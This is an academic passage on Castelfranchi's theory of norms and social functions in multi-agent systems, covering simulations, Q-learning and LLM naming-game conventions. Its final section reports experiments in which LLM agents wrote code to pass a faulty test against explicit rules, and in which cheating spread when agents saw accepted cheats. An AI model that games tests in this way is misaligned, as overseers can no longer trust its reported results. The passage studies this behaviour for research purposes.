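One of the test environments is a grid on which agents move and colour the cells red, black or grey. An agent may try to minimise interference with the colours already there, copy its neighbours or, if it can recognise norms, follow the most salient one. Painting a cell red adds 2 points of interference for every black cell in view and 0.75 for every grey one. Painting it black adds 2 for every red cell and 0.75 for every grey one, and painting it grey adds 0.75 for every red or black cell.

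If an agent sees four red cells, two black and three grey, the interference values are 6.25 for red, 10.25 for black and 4.5 for grey. An agent that wants to avoid interference will choose grey, whereas one that copies the most common colour will choose red. Copying one's neighbours can therefore lead to a different choice from doing what suits one best, and a norm could favour either.

The clearest comparison comes from Andrighetto and Cecconi (2010), in *The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence*. They simulated one population of norm recognisers and another of agents that only imitated others. When agents moved from one social setting to another, only the norm recognisers could settle stably on a single behaviour. This makes sense because they keep their beliefs when they move, instead of copying whoever is there.

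Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, introduced a barrier that stopped agents from moving between settings. Norm recognisers could then form new norms, regardless of which actions were most frequent. The recognition rule suggests how. Suppose that 60 per cent of agents do one thing without comment, while 35 per cent do another and tell everyone that they must do it too. An observer with a threshold of 30 per cent will conclude that there is a norm in favour of the less common action, whereas an agent that imitated the majority would not.

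These results support Castelfranchi's view that recognising a norm can have effects that copying behaviour doesn't have, but they don't settle how much of the difference is due to recognising norms as such. EMIL-A has a long-term memory, and an agent that simply remembered what most agents did in the last place it visited might also behave more steadily when it moved. Comparing norm recognisers with imitators that had such a memory would be useful. In the coloured world, Cecconi and colleagues also used a simplified EMIL-A in which the recognition module alone guides decisions. This version leaves out the steps at which an agent could decide to break a norm it has recognised, as people often do.

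For evidence from outside simulations, Cecconi and colleagues cite a six-year study at the University of Virginia, in which correcting students' mistaken beliefs about campus drinking led to a large fall in alcohol-related harm. This is good evidence that people's beliefs about a collective pattern can change their behaviour. But students who simply copied one another would also have changed their behaviour once they had the right figures. Better evidence of norm recognition would come from a campus where most students drank heavily, but newcomers followed a sizeable minority who didn't and who said that nobody should.

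## What does the theory ask of multi-agent learning, and has it been done?

Castelfranchi published the main statement of his theory in a journal issue on multi-agent learning edited by the computer scientist Ron Sun. As Sun (2001) announced in *Special issue on multi-agent learning*, the issue contained five research articles, and Castelfranchi's was by far the longest. The others dealt with learning in games, learning about other agents, teams of robots, and self-fulfilling prophecies. In his editorial, *Individual action and collective function*, Sun asked how social structures and relations interact with multi-agent learning.

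Most researchers in the field were working on something simpler. *Learning in multi-agent systems* (Alonso, D'Inverno and colleagues, 2001) reports that they mostly took algorithms designed for a single learner and used them in multi-agent systems. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) had already criticised this approach because the standard mathematics treats other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, even though they learn too. Littman's alternative covered two agents with directly opposed goals.

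Other methods, from logic, let an agent draw general rules from its successes and failures, and methods from biology let it learn from others. The simplest biological method is contagion, as in the rule "if others are fleeing, flee also". Alonso and colleagues point out that contagion isn't really learning, though it can produce useful group behaviour.

### Reinforcing beliefs and goals

In 1998 Castelfranchi called for a more complex form of reinforcement learning that would act on the beliefs and goals behind an action as well as on rules and associations. The third step of his five-step model depends on this kind of learning.

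In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and corrects the estimate after acting. The best-known version, Q-learning, uses this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, and r is the reward the agent just received. The "max" term is the value of the best action available in the next situation, s′, and γ sets how much the future counts. The square bracket is the difference between how well things went and how well the agent expected them to go. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The formula does not represent why the action worked.

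Castelfranchi mentions the example of giving way at road crossings but doesn't develop it, so the details here are a reconstruction. A driver moves to a town with an unmarked crossroads. She gives way to the first car she meets to avoid a scrape, and the driver behind that car stops to let her through. The same thing happens the next day.

Suppose each crossing earns a reward of 10, the learning rate α is 0.2, and later rewards don't count. Over two crossings, the value of giving way in a car at this crossroads rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3.6. If the agent stores its values in a simple table, it learns nothing else, so the entries for walking and cycling stay the same.

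Now suppose she learns the belief that people here give way. She starts out thinking that half of drivers do. Each good experience moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards certainty, from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.68. This can change what she does on foot. If stepping off the kerb is worth 1 when the driver stops and −2 when he doesn't, its expected value is 3p − 2, where p is her estimate. When she arrived, that was −0.5, so she waited, but now it is 0.04, so she steps out. She may also ride her bicycle differently.

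The social function comes from the other drivers. Those she lets through also conclude that people here give way, and they give way to others, sometimes to her. She only wanted to avoid a scrape, but her caution helps maintain a custom that makes her more inclined to give way again.

A learner can apply a belief in new situations, which makes the belief useful but can also make it dangerous. If drivers in a town stop for cars but not for pedestrians, two pleasant car trips can teach a learner to expect drivers to stop when she is on foot, and so to walk into traffic.

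The contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning is also less sharp than it looks in the example. A neural network that estimates values can apply what it learns to similar situations, and some reinforcement learners build a model of how their surroundings respond, which is something like a set of beliefs. But a belief isn't tied to a particular action. A fleeing bank robber who believes that people here give way will drive straight through, while a learned preference for giving way would be no use to him.

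Wellman and Hu, who contributed to Sun's issue, had come close to Castelfranchi's demand in 1998. In *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, they simulated agents that exchange goods, including one that models how the others will respond to it. The system reliably settled into a state in which everyone's expectations came true, but which state it reached depended heavily on the modelling agent's initial beliefs, because that agent's actions tended to fulfil its expectations. At the crossroads, a driver who expects nobody to give way would push in, leading others to do the same and confirming her expectation.

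This is a loop that runs through a belief, and probably the clearest early example of what Castelfranchi had in mind. It also shows that an agent that models the others could end up worse off than if it had never tried. Alonso and colleagues likewise cite work in which some levels of awareness of other agents hurt performance. Castelfranchi could reply that he wants to explain how societies work, whether or not the agents in them do well.

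### Learning without a goal

In his 2022 paper, Castelfranchi goes further into how reinforcement and goals fit together. He argues that some actions that look goal-directed come from what he calls anticipatory classifiers, which link a condition to an action and an expected result. For example, a driver sees brake lights ahead, presses the brake, and expects the car to slow. When it does, the link gets stronger.

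A true goal works in the opposite direction, from the state the agent wants to an action that would bring it about. Both mechanisms involve the future, but only a true goal involves choosing an action for the sake of its result. Castelfranchi uses the distinction to explain why we can be mistaken about people's motives. Avoiding guilt may reinforce decent behaviour, but most decent people want to be good rather than to avoid a feeling.

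Castelfranchi thinks the two devices work together. Someone who intends to open a door doesn't intend each bend of her fingers, because trained routines control those movements. Reinforcement also strengthens the assumptions and plans behind a successful action, such as walking to the office, and a person's attachment to her values. He insists that this happens without her reasoning about it.

That last claim creates a difficulty. The driver in the example learned from evidence, since she saw other drivers stop. Castelfranchi's reinforcement would strengthen a belief simply because an action based on it went well, and actions can go well for other reasons. A man who avoids walking under ladders out of superstition also avoids falling paint, and that success would strengthen his superstition. In Castelfranchi's example of a panic attack, fear strengthens the belief in danger that caused it,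 which shows how far such a loop can take a belief from the facts. An engineer would want to know which of the two kinds of learning to build, but Castelfranchi gives no update rule from which she could work this out.

### Programming a society indirectly

In *Engineering Social Order* (2000), Castelfranchi discusses the design of societies of agents. Designers can program each agent, but they can't program the society directly, because its behaviour consists of what the agents do to one another. They can only set the conditions, such as what agents see of one another's behaviour, and observe the result. This is called indirect programming.

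The designers also have several kinds of control to work with. Castelfranchi classifies social control by whether anybody intends it and whether it is centralised. Applied to the crossroads, with invented examples, his grid looks like this:

| | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Police fine drivers who push in. | Drivers hoot at anyone who pushes in. |
| Unintended | The council installs a camera to count cars, and drivers behave because they think it is there to catch them. | Each driver who gives way leads others to expect it and to do the same. |

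Social functions mostly belong in the bottom right-hand corner, where a designer has the least direct control. For example, she can raise a fine, but she can't order drivers to have expectations.

### Conventions among language models

For a long time, researchers who wanted agents with anything like beliefs had to write the belief-forming rules themselves, as Castelfranchi's colleagues did for their norm-recognising agents. With language models, they can run societies of agents whose responses nobody wrote in advance. We can look for Castelfranchi's loop in two sets of experiments on such societies, though neither was designed to test his theory.

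Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five games. It was told to maximise its own score, but not that it belonged to a population.

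All the populations settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 did too. No agent was aiming at a common convention, and none knew enough to aim at one.

The population also developed preferences that its members didn't start with. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is indistinguishable from chance. They almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third game, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. Agents then met M more often in successful games, so they used it more, and the population tended to settle on it.

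The experimenters also planted agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and which letter the population had started with.

The convention looks like a social function by Castelfranchi's definition. It is an unintended effect of the agents' choices, and it makes them more likely to choose the same way again. It is much less clear whether it works through their beliefs. An agent with no beliefs about anyone would behave much the same if it kept its letter after a match and copied its partner's after a mismatch. Ashery and colleagues also found that a minimal mathematical model of the naming game reproduced the agents' rising success rate. This fits Macy's view that simple rules could explain a good deal of cooperation.

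Changing the goal could show whether agents believed their partners would say M or had merely picked up a habit of saying it. Once everyone was using M, the experimenters could announce that agents would now score points for *not* matching. An agent that believed its partner would say M should immediately say Q, while one acting from habit would keep saying M for a while. Ashery and colleagues didn't try this, and they recorded the agents' choices without measuring their beliefs separately.

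Another worry is that language models have read about such games. The team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The objection is less serious for Castelfranchi's purposes, because the convention affects the agents' choices regardless of where they learned to respond to it. But if an agent is recognising a familiar game, there is less reason to say that it has formed a belief about its partners.

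### Cheating among AI agents

The second set of experiments bears more directly on agents' beliefs, because it varied what agents had reason to think about the same behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

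Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code was bound to fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of code their teammates had submitted, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and were not given the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The designer had set a condition for accepting code, and the agents drew a conclusion from it that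 contradicted an explicit rule.

After that the agents influenced one another. In one experiment, putting a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44 per cent to 96 per cent. An agent cheats to get its own code through, but that code then appears in the record and makes the next agent more likely to cheat. The picnic site example has the same structure, and Vaid cites Cialdini's research on littering.

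Vaid considers two explanations for what passes from one agent to the next. The accepted cheat may act as permission, by showing that the system tolerates cheating. Or it may supply a method, since every honest solution fails the faulty test and the cheat passes. The first explanation is much closer to what Castelfranchi wanted, because it requires something like a belief about how things are done in the system, while the second requires only a working example.

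The results for rejected cheats suggest that permission doesn't fully explain the copying, since most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. When the record had neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated. Alonso and colleagues report a similar finding in rats, which come to prefer a food they smell on another rat's breath regardless of how eating it affected that rat.

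Still, the odds that an agent would copy a cheat were about 22 times as high when the cheat's record was labelled "accepted" as when it had another label or none. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 per cent to 68 per cent, although the code was still available. If the agents had only picked up a method, that line should not have affected how often they copied it.

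The results for warnings from honest agents support the same conclusion. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record had accepted it. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect.

If agents had learned a belief, it should also have affected what they did elsewhere, as the driver's belief affected how she walked. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those who had begun with an empty record. This result looks most like Castelfranchi's proposal, but it isn't decisive, because most agents who saw an accepted cheat had presumably gone on to cheat, and they may just have carried on. The models' weights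 never changed, and when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of whatever the first agent had learned didn't outlast the conversation.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. Yet on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A bare example may spread only within one task, while acceptance teaches agents something they take to the next, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

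Vaid tried once to look for the belief directly, by probing the internal activations of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe measured how closely the model's state resembled its state after being told that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. This is the right kind of measurement, but the margins of error overlap, and Vaid didn't show that changing this internal state would change the cheating.

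These results aren't evidence about goals, because the instructions gave the agents their aims and Vaid didn't test whether seeing accepted cheats made them care more about acceptance. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so seeing accepted cheats doesn't make the loop inevitable.

The two explanations also suggest different remedies for a designer who can only set conditions. If cheating spreads because agents think the system allows it, she should have the system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. If it spreads because agents learn how to cheat from the record, she should remove rejected cheats from it, which Vaid proposes as a future experiment.
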